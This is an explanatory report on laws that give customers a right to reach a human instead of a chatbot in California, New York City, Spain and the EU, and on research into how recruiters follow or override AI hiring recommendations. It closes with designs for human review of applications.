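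Both sides had money at stake. Nine of the ten supporters on the Senate committee's list were labour organisations, which also worry about chatbots replacing their members, and the 22 opponents were mostly trade associations. Survey results are consistent with the supporters' view of what customers want. In an Ipsos white paper cited by the Assembly committee, 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solve their problems effectively.

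The Senate committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. If these answers are even roughly right, many customers who ask for a person will give up before the 15 minutes are over, and the company may record them as no longer needing help.

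In another complaint, dated 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) objected to covering services that businesses sell to each other. The final Act largely resolves this by exempting channels intended solely for business-to-business communication and defining a customer as a natural person.

Companies that sell support software are already adapting. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. Zendesk's pricing makes escalation cheaper for deployers, but Zendesk earns more when the chatbot finishes alone. Deployers should therefore check how readily the default settings transfer a customer.

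### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed rules against what it calls "doom loops". *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the Mamdani administration described the proposal as the first of its kind in the country. California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier, but the two measures differ enough to give the claim some basis. The city's rules would apply to companies of any size that do business there, and would regulate both the quality of the automated service and how customers get out of it.

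New York City's proposed rules cover any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including phone menus and AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative.

A company that promises customer service would commit a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information. This goes further than California's AB 1609, which an unhelpful chatbot doesn't violate as long as nobody asks for a person.

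Brinsa describes New York City's rule as a *rebuttable presumption*. If a company offers no way to reach a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rules, but the company can try to prove otherwise. A very small business whose automated line solves nearly everything might succeed, depending on how the city applied the test. News reports made the right to a human sound firmer. In the less detailed *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, Gold (2026) wrote that companies would have to connect people quickly to a human if the chatbot couldn't help.

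The standard way to avoid the presumption is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line for a human and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, the company may instead offer one of these:

- the hours when people are available
- a number to call
- an email address
- an online form
- live chat
- text messaging
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the answer.

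These alternatives vary a lot in value. A promise to call back by 4 p.m. commits the company to a time, while an email may go unanswered. Letting companies use these alternatives when the line is too long also gives them an incentive to understaff, because a company that employs too few people will always have a long line. The final rules would work better if the city made clear that long lines caused by chronic understaffing don't qualify.

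#### Yearly figures

California requires no records, but New York would make companies compile figures at least once a year. These would include the number of automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a human, and the number that involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The two figures are useful together because, as Brinsa explains, many companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human. A customer who gives up raises that rate just as much as one who gets a refund. Counting a conversation as "resolved" requires more than containment, and the 72-hour figure partly checks that count, since many people whose problem persists will come back. Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure, partly because they miss customers who give up for good. A company that already logs customer identities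 and transfers could easily produce both figures, but deciding honestly what "resolved" means would be harder.

#### Technology is no defence

The proposal also has a general clause that using or relying on a technology would not be a defence to violating any law or rule DCWP enforces. The department took this position on chatbots in September, in a joint statement with two other city agencies, and the clause would make it a rule.

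The clause applies well beyond customer support. DCWP also enforces Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring tools, so an employer that skipped its bias audit couldn't defend itself by blaming the software. In customer support, the clause makes a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed, plus $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

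#### Status

The rules are still a proposal. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed them as proposed on 17 November, two days before the scheduled public hearing, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Samuel Levine, the DCWP commissioner, said the start date would depend on how many comments the department received and that companies would get a transition period.

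According to WilmerHale, the department is writing rules because it currently can't challenge an unconscionable practice without first going through a long rulemaking process. The UNCAP Act, introduced in the City Council on 12 November, would remove that requirement. If it passes, the department could pursue the worst doom loops even if these rules stall or are weakened.

### Spain and the European Union

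Spain already has a general customer service law, Law 10/2025. Companies it covers may not rely only on automated systems for customer service, and a customer can ask for a person. The law applies to basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecoms, and to other large companies, roughly those with at least 250 employees or a turnover above €50 million. That threshold is about a tenth of California's. The law took effect in late December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, so the grace period ends within weeks.

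Spain's time limit is three minutes, much shorter than California's, but companies only have to meet it for 95% of calls on average. California's rule applies to each customer's request, but Spain's applies to the service as a whole, which leaves some room for slow answers during a peak. Companies in Spain also have to measure their waiting times to know whether they comply. Spain's design seems to answer the objection about storms and Christmas better than California's, but it doesn't protect the remaining 5% of callers, who may all be calling on the same busy day.

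The EU has no equivalent that applies to every company. The closest is Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance and has applied since 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person who responds must use the same language as the pre-contract information. The directive doesn't set a time limit, and its main purpose is to make sure consumers understand what they are buying. A consumer who disputes a charge after signing would have to argue that theirs is a justified case.

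Other EU rules cover contact with customers in general. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give a telephone number and an email address before the customer buys, but it doesn't require a human to answer either. The Digital Services Act is stricter about online intermediaries, which include marketplaces and social networks. Article 12 requires them to let users communicate with them directly and rapidly, by means that do not rely solely on automated tools, though it doesn't define "rapidly". If a chatbot itself makes a decision with a significant effect, such as closing an account that a seller depends on for income, article 22 of the GDPR may give the person affected a separate right to human intervention.

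Since August 2026, article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. The article doesn't give customers a right to speak to a person instead. The human oversight rules in article 14 apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary support chatbot isn't one.

The Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law, could create a wider EU right to reach a person. The European Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Even if the proposal includes this right, the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it before companies had to comply.

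### Who can trigger a handover

| Rule | Who can start it | How fast | What the human must be able to do | What the company must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | The customer, in business hours | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Provide service or support; no power to fix the problem required | Nothing |
| California, AB 578 | A food delivery customer | Promptly | No specific powers listed | No handover log specified |
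| New York City (proposed) | The customer, in a single step | No fixed limit; an estimated wait, or an alternative such as a callback | Overall service must be reasonable and timely | Yearly figures, including resolutions without transfer and repeat use within 72 hours |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | The customer | 95% of calls within three minutes on average | Deal with the query, with suitable training | Proof of complaints and measures of service quality |
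| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | A financial services customer, mainly before signing | No fixed limit | Explain the contract in the right language | No handover log specified |
| EU, Digital Services Act, article 12 | A user of an online intermediary | "Rapidly" | No specific powers listed | No handover log specified |
| EU, AI Act, article 50 | Nobody; it requires disclosure only | Does not apply | Does not apply | No handover log specified |

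Every rule in the table that gives customers a right to a person requires them to ask for one. No rule sets a confidence threshold, an estimated probability of being right below which the chatbot must escalate instead of answering, or requires a company to check whether its chatbot's stated confidence is reliable. New York comes closest, because a company that can be fined for repeatedly giving wrong information has a reason to catch those answers itself, though it would still be free to choose how.

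A right to reach a person within 15 minutes doesn't help customers who believe a chatbot's wrong answer, because they have no reason to ask for a person. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought the tickets and flew, and brought a case when the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate him, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

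## What recruiters do with the power to override

People who can override a hiring tool sometimes copy its recommendations almost exactly and sometimes pay them little attention. At one Danish job portal, recruiters seem to have made the AI's shortlists fairer. The results depend heavily on who took part and what was at stake. Members of the public choosing between invented candidates may behave differently from professionals, who may in turn behave differently in an experiment than when they have a job to fill.

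Few of the studies include an override button. Participants usually see a recommendation and then make their own choice, so an override here means any choice that goes against the recommendation.

### Members of the public

The University of Washington study mentioned earlier, in which people followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time, tested members of the public. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants screened applicants for 16 jobs, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

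In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four had résumés of about equal quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers threw out any round in which a participant picked him. Since three places don't divide evenly between two groups, participants had to pick more people from one group, and the researchers recorded which.

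The first round had no AI. The next three showed simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in the researchers' tests, or favoured the other group by the same margin. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which participants chose two white candidates and one from the other group.

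| What the AI did | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Made no recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| Was neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched its own. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, participants resisted a little. Each participant saw only one moderately biased round, so nobody could have noticed a pattern. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time can't notice one either, unless the employer shows them results across many shortlists.

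Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and others took it afterwards. The test times how quickly people pair racial groups with words and pictures about social status, and many employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first was associated with a shift of about 13% towards Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs, and away from Asian candidates in poorly paid ones, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. A University of Washington summary describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports. The researchers also estimated the shift across all the rounds together, including those with no AI. There is therefore little evidence that the test helped anyone override a biased recommendation.

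Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against them. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when the bias contradicted those stereotypes, perhaps because people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily.

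The experiment probably exaggerates how closely people follow AI in ordinary hiring. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. People also have little basis for choosing between such similar candidates. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) asked 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador to choose between closely matched candidates in pairs, without AI help. Overall, their pattern of choices was much closer to random picking than to an AI's choices. A recommendation can easily change a decision that close. Real applicants often differ more, although many near the cut-off don't.

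### HR professionals in an experiment

Professionals followed AI much less closely in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

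The researchers had 528 members of the public add up as many sums as they could in five minutes. Each HR professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire". They could see each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done at the sums. The banking professionals made similar choices about whom to lend to.

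About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

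The JRC has given two accurate descriptions of this result that sound contradictory. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. The first describes how much participants followed the AI, and the second compares the two AIs.

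It is still misleading to say that participants "ignored" the AI. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The AI influenced each decision only weakly, but always in the same direction, which was enough to reverse the overall result.

Participants also brought biases of their own. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Their overrides cost them money too, since most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. (The researchers kept no separate test data, so the AI may have been less accurate than it looked.)

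Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons why professionals might not correct an AI. These participants saw their job as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

Expertise might explain why the professionals resisted the AI and the public didn't, but the experiments' different conditions could explain it equally well. The JRC's participants chose between visibly different applicants and saw how the AI had graded each trait, while the Washington participants had four minutes and four equally good résumés. Wilson and colleagues also found that previous hiring experience made no significant difference to their results.

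### Recruiters with real jobs to fill

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them 100 recommended candidates before they start searching. They can work through the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled this way between April 2023 and July 2025.

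They measured gender fairness by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 7% of the women and 10% of the men, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a higher ratio means recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men. The measure resembles the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable, though the rule has no special standing in Denmark.

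| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters skipped the AI's list and searched | 0.813 |
| Recruiters checked the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from the later search | 0.876 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates for every vacancy.

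Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together were fairer than either alone. That may be right, but the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so a batch of construction vacancies could lower it even if every recruiter was fair. If recruiters skipped the list more often in male-dominated fields, that alone could produce the gap between 0.813 and 0.854.

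A better comparison includes only the vacancies for which recruiters checked the list. The AI's top candidates for those jobs had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The mix of jobs can't explain the difference because the jobs are the same, so on this measure the recruiters improved the outcome.

It's less clear how they did so, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diverse shortlists, consciously or not. They also suggest that the AI learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, the masking may have helped today's recruiters judge the CVs without that bias. Careful reading also seems to have helped. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 for the CVs that appeared on their screens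 to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted.

Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know whom the companies hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' changes led to better employees. The changes at least don't seem to have made the contacts less relevant, since fairer shortlists drew about as many positive replies from candidates as less fair ones.

### Whether overrides lead to better hires

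The best-known evidence against overrides comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study of 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm much simpler than current AI labelled them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the label but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

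The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was still available, or hired a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Workers hired by the managers who made the most exceptions left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those workers should have been better than other managers' hires. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

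This suggests that many of the overrides came from bias or mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned down the job would appear to have overruled the test. The power to make exceptions also wasn't randomly assigned among managers. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said the pattern did not hold for every manager, and that a lot depends on how a firm designs and monitors the process. A high override rate could therefore mean managers are perceptive or that they are biased.

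Recruiters can also fail by overriding too little. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter no AI, a perfect AI, or an AI that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus for their own accuracy.

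Recruiters with the 85% AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which is another reason to doubt that expertise alone protects against automation bias.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. Making the right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking a résumé carefully always gives the right answer but takes effort, which reduces this payoff by *C*. Trusting the AI takes no effort but is sometimes wrong. The recruiter therefore checks only if the AI leaves enough doubt, meaning that the estimated probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

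Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the AI makes the recruiter 75% sure about a candidate, trusting it is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks and gets the decision right. If a better AI makes the recruiter 85% sure, trusting it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 15% of the time. As the AI approaches perfection, the problem disappears because there are no errors left to catch.

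Recruiters make mistakes when they check, so the model overstates what a careful recruiter can add. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and did not lead to any actual hires. But recruiters will probably be more tempted to stop checking as hiring tools improve, and stopping will do harm as long as a careful recruiter could still catch some of the errors.

#### Newer field experiments

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in real hiring at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants and writes a report on their skills. Two of the four authors also work at micro1. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview, but only some of the recruiters saw the reports. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen reports. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen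 with a report and 29% of those chosen without one. Because there were only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

The recruiters who saw the reports picked candidates with automated résumé scores that were 5.6 points lower on average. They were more willing to go against one algorithm's score when they had other evidence, though that evidence also came from an AI.

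The second experiment comes closer to showing how recruiters use the power to override in a busy recruitment drive. The platform invited 25,536 applicants for a junior engineering job to an AI interview, and 19,133 of them never completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist those people but did not consider them, so the power to override did not help three-quarters of the applicants. Recruiters on the platform also seldom open the interview videos and transcripts that come with the reports. The finalists again did better than those from the ordinary process, by 20 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for candidates' characteristics.

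Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a much larger experiment, with 70,000 applicants. AI interviews increased job offers by 12% and 30-day retention by 17% compared with interviews by human recruiters. The experiment is good evidence for AI interviewing, but it can't show whether overriding an AI's recommendation helps, because human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

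To find that out, researchers would have to vary what recruiters see and what they may change. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, calls for randomised comparisons between recruiters working alone, recruiters who see an AI's prediction and recruiters who also see the evidence behind it. It also recommends recording how often reviewers correct the AI and how serious the errors are. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a trial registered in August, randomly assigns AI-assisted CV screening and tracks how employees later perform. It could provide the outcome data that Jobindex and micro1 lack, but it would measure the effect of AI assistance rather than the effect of allowing recruiters to disagree with the AI.

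### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that many policies on human oversight do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
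2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, such as reliably spotting the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The oversight therefore provides little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification. Private employers don't answer to voters in this way, but the rest of the argument applies fairly easily to hiring.

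The third step has some support. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which job seekers chose between hypothetical profiles. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a profile if a human made the decision after seeing the AI's suggestions than if the AI decided alone. A right of appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit all had smaller effects. The participants were reacting to a description of who decides, so an employer whose recruiters approve everything the AI suggests could presumably appeal to them just as much.

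The strongest reply to Green is that oversight often fails but doesn't have to. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues argued that effective overseers need enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Kaya and Bogers think Jobindex's process is in line with those conditions, and its recruiters improved the gender balance of the AI's list. The recruiters also did their own searches and could ignore the AI entirely, which may have kept them engaged. Without their discretion, Jobindex would have been left with the AI's ratio of about 0.7. On this view, the Washington results are a reason to change the conditions in which people review recommendations and test again.

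Green could answer that one job portal is weak evidence, and that most employers have tested nothing. But Green also asks for evidence that oversight works, so the two sides mainly disagree about what to do before that evidence exists. Green would wait for it before using the algorithm, while a defender of oversight might let an employer start using the algorithm and measure how well oversight works during use. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of how well human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could even make things worse for the people affected.

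The studies support Green about the most common arrangement, in which a person sees a score and then chooses, but they don't show that people are incapable of the task. The Jobindex recruiters did part of it on real vacancies, which should count for more than a simulation with members of the public, even though the simulation had the cleaner design. However, they improved only the gender balance of the people they contacted, and none of these studies shows real recruiters making better hires by overriding a modern AI tool. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore seems reasonable where a wrong rejection would be hard to detect or undo, as it usually is in hiring. An employer could meet much of that demand by testing the tool on past applications, with recruiters reviewing its output, before using it to reject anyone.

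## Designing a hiring review in which overrides can happen

An employer's choices before anyone applies partly determine how often recruiters disagree with a hiring tool and how often they are right to disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but seldom in hiring. Much of the evidence comes from doctors diagnosing skin lesions, volunteers judging criminal cases and people labelling distorted pictures, so it may not fully apply to recruitment.

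An employer should first write down which error the review is meant to find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, works through the example of a tool that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100 and could rate some applicants below their real suitability. Reviewers would miss that error if they read only the files of applicants who scored well.

### Which applicants a person sees

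Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool shortlists 100. At four minutes a file, a recruiter needs just under 7 hours to review the shortlist and about 67 hours to review everyone. Suppose also that, unknown to the employer, 45 of the 900 rejections are mistakes a careful reader would spot.

**Reviewing everyone** could correct all 45 mistakes but probably won't, because a recruiter with 67 hours of reading and a ranked list will be tempted to skim the lowest-ranked files. If the recruiter does properly consider each file, this is the only one of the three designs that takes every rejection outside the UK's rules on solely automated decisions.

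**Reviewing the shortlist plus a random sample** of 100 rejections takes about 13 hours. The sample will contain about five of the 45 mistakes, and the other 40 applicants stay rejected. The main benefit is an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If the recruiter finds five mistakes in the sample, the employer can infer that there are roughly 45 in total, which is a good reason to read the rest. Finding no mistakes is less reassuring than it looks, because even if 25 of the 900 rejections were wrong, there is about a 5% chance that a random 100 would include none of them.

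The sample has to be random. Recruiters tend to look just below the cut-off, but a tool that misreads a foreign qualification may rank a strong applicant at the bottom.

Reviewing a sample checks the tool, but 800 applicants in this design get no human consideration. In two pieces of draft guidance, the ICO says that spot checks don't meet its requirements for human review. They don't amount to meaningful human involvement because some decisions never receive any (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026), and they don't satisfy the right to human intervention because the applicant has to be the one who asks for it (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026).

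**Openly automating rejection** means telling the 900 applicants that software rejected them and letting any of them ask for a person to review the decision. If 2% ask, as in the earlier illustration, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews add nine hours to the seven needed for the shortlist. If wrongly rejected applicants ask no more often than anyone else, the reviewer will see only about one of the 45 who were wrongly rejected. If they are five times as likely to ask, the reviewer will see four or five.

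| Design | Recruiter's time | Mistakes it could correct | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 67 hours | Up to 45 | Mistakes in files the recruiter skims |
| Shortlist plus 100 random rejections | 13 hours | About 5, plus an estimate of the total | Most mistakes about individuals |
| Automated rejection with review on request | 16 hours | About 1 to 5 | Anyone who doesn't ask |

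An employer that doesn't have time to read every application should probably combine the last two designs. Together they take about 22 hours, a third of the 67 hours needed for a full review, and the sample can reveal a bad tool even if hardly anyone complains. But a full review isn't excessive when the job is senior or the employer is filling several posts from the same pool. The case for automating is much stronger at 10,000 applications than at 1,000.

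Employers should describe their review process honestly, whichever design they choose. *Algorithms in the hiring room* (James and Capper, 2026) mentions a student who received a rejection less than two minutes after applying, so an employer could not plausibly claim that someone had spent four minutes reviewing that application.

### Judging before seeing the score

Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first, then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing the assessment first is part of the problem.

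In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave assessments that matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the rest judged first. Across this and a second experiment, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. They also describe a food-choice experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with a similar result, although judging first didn't fully protect people there.

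The drawback of judging first is that people become attached to their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. When the AI disagreed with someone's initial answer and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They resisted bad advice well largely because they resisted advice in general. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, this resistance reduced their overall accuracy.

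Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, in a simulation based on answers people had already given.

But it was about 12 points less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, probably because people often get wrong the same cases an AI gets wrong. An employer might still choose this method to get the most accurate shortlist overall, but has less reason to if it mainly wants to catch the tool's mistakes. Ties arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so for 1,000 applicants the method would also add 15 to 33 hours to the original 67.

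The Danish job portal Jobindex is a partial counterexample. Its recruiters produced their most gender-balanced lists when they looked at the AI's candidates first and then searched for more. The balance also improved over the 27 months, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters needed time to learn the model's strengths and weaknesses. However, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, and gender balance isn't the same as accuracy. Seeing an AI's list first may also do less harm when recruiters can add people it left out.

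In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer can get much of the benefit of judging first without adding files to review. It can shuffle the 100 shortlisted files together with the 100 sampled rejections, hide the scores and ask the recruiter whom to interview. The shuffling is needed because a recruiter who knows that a file came from the rejected pile also knows the tool's decision. Once the recruiter has chosen, the software can reveal the scores and send the disagreements to a second reviewer. The recruiter's choices also give the employer a blind baseline, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends for studying how people and AI disagree.

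### What appears beside the score

The explanations many tools give for their scores help less than one might hope. Berger and colleagues compared their method, which keeps the judgements separate, with 16 versions of explained AI advice. Their method was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three came from a task in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did barely better than chance on their own. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. A wrong score can come with plausible reasons, which may persuade a busy reader more than the score alone.

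On-screen warnings don't help much either. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, some of them with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. On the patterns where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 4% for people without the AI, 35% for people with it, and 32% for people who were also warned about its errors.

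Giving the recruiter evidence about the *candidate* seems more useful. In the micro1 experiments, some recruiters saw a report on each applicant's AI interview. Aka and colleagues looked only at finalists whose résumé scores were below the maximum for their role. Of those chosen with reports, 62% had at least mid-level ratings on all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from résumés. However, an AI wrote the reports, so the applicant's own answers should be one click away.

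The employer can also break the judgement into smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test using 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers helped people when the AI was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. That pattern didn't appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. Before seeing the score, a recruiter could likewise record whether an applicant has managed a budget and where the application shows it.

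### Decisions made before the score exists

Even a recruiter who judges every file first may be using criteria that an AI wrote. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Almost all of them felt in control of hiring decisions, but their descriptions of the work suggest that AI had often decided a good deal before they made any decision.

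One director's team uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager and pick out its themes. AI then helps turn these into interview questions and a scoring rubric, and the director said the team doesn't have to do much beyond that. One recruiter uses a tool that filters applicants and sees no need to double-check whom it removes. Another sends AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who very rarely read the transcripts. A human still makes the final choice, and can truthfully say that no AI made the decision.

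The director also described a time when the team used an AI-written rubric without properly checking it. One criterion didn't belong, but nobody noticed because it was seventh on the list, and it led to inappropriate rankings of candidates.

An error like that could go undetected even in the blind sample. If the recruiter rereads 100 rejected files using the same faulty rubric, they will agree with the tool and report no problems. Reviewers should therefore work from requirements that the hiring manager has approved line by line. Someone also needs the authority to change the rubric and rescore all 1,000 applicants, since overriding one score leaves everyone else's unchanged.

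Filters need the same check, especially since the ICO doesn't count the outcome of a yes/no screening question as an automated decision. If an AI-drafted job description lists a degree that the job doesn't need, and someone makes that degree a screening question, the filter will reject good applicants before the tool scores anyone.

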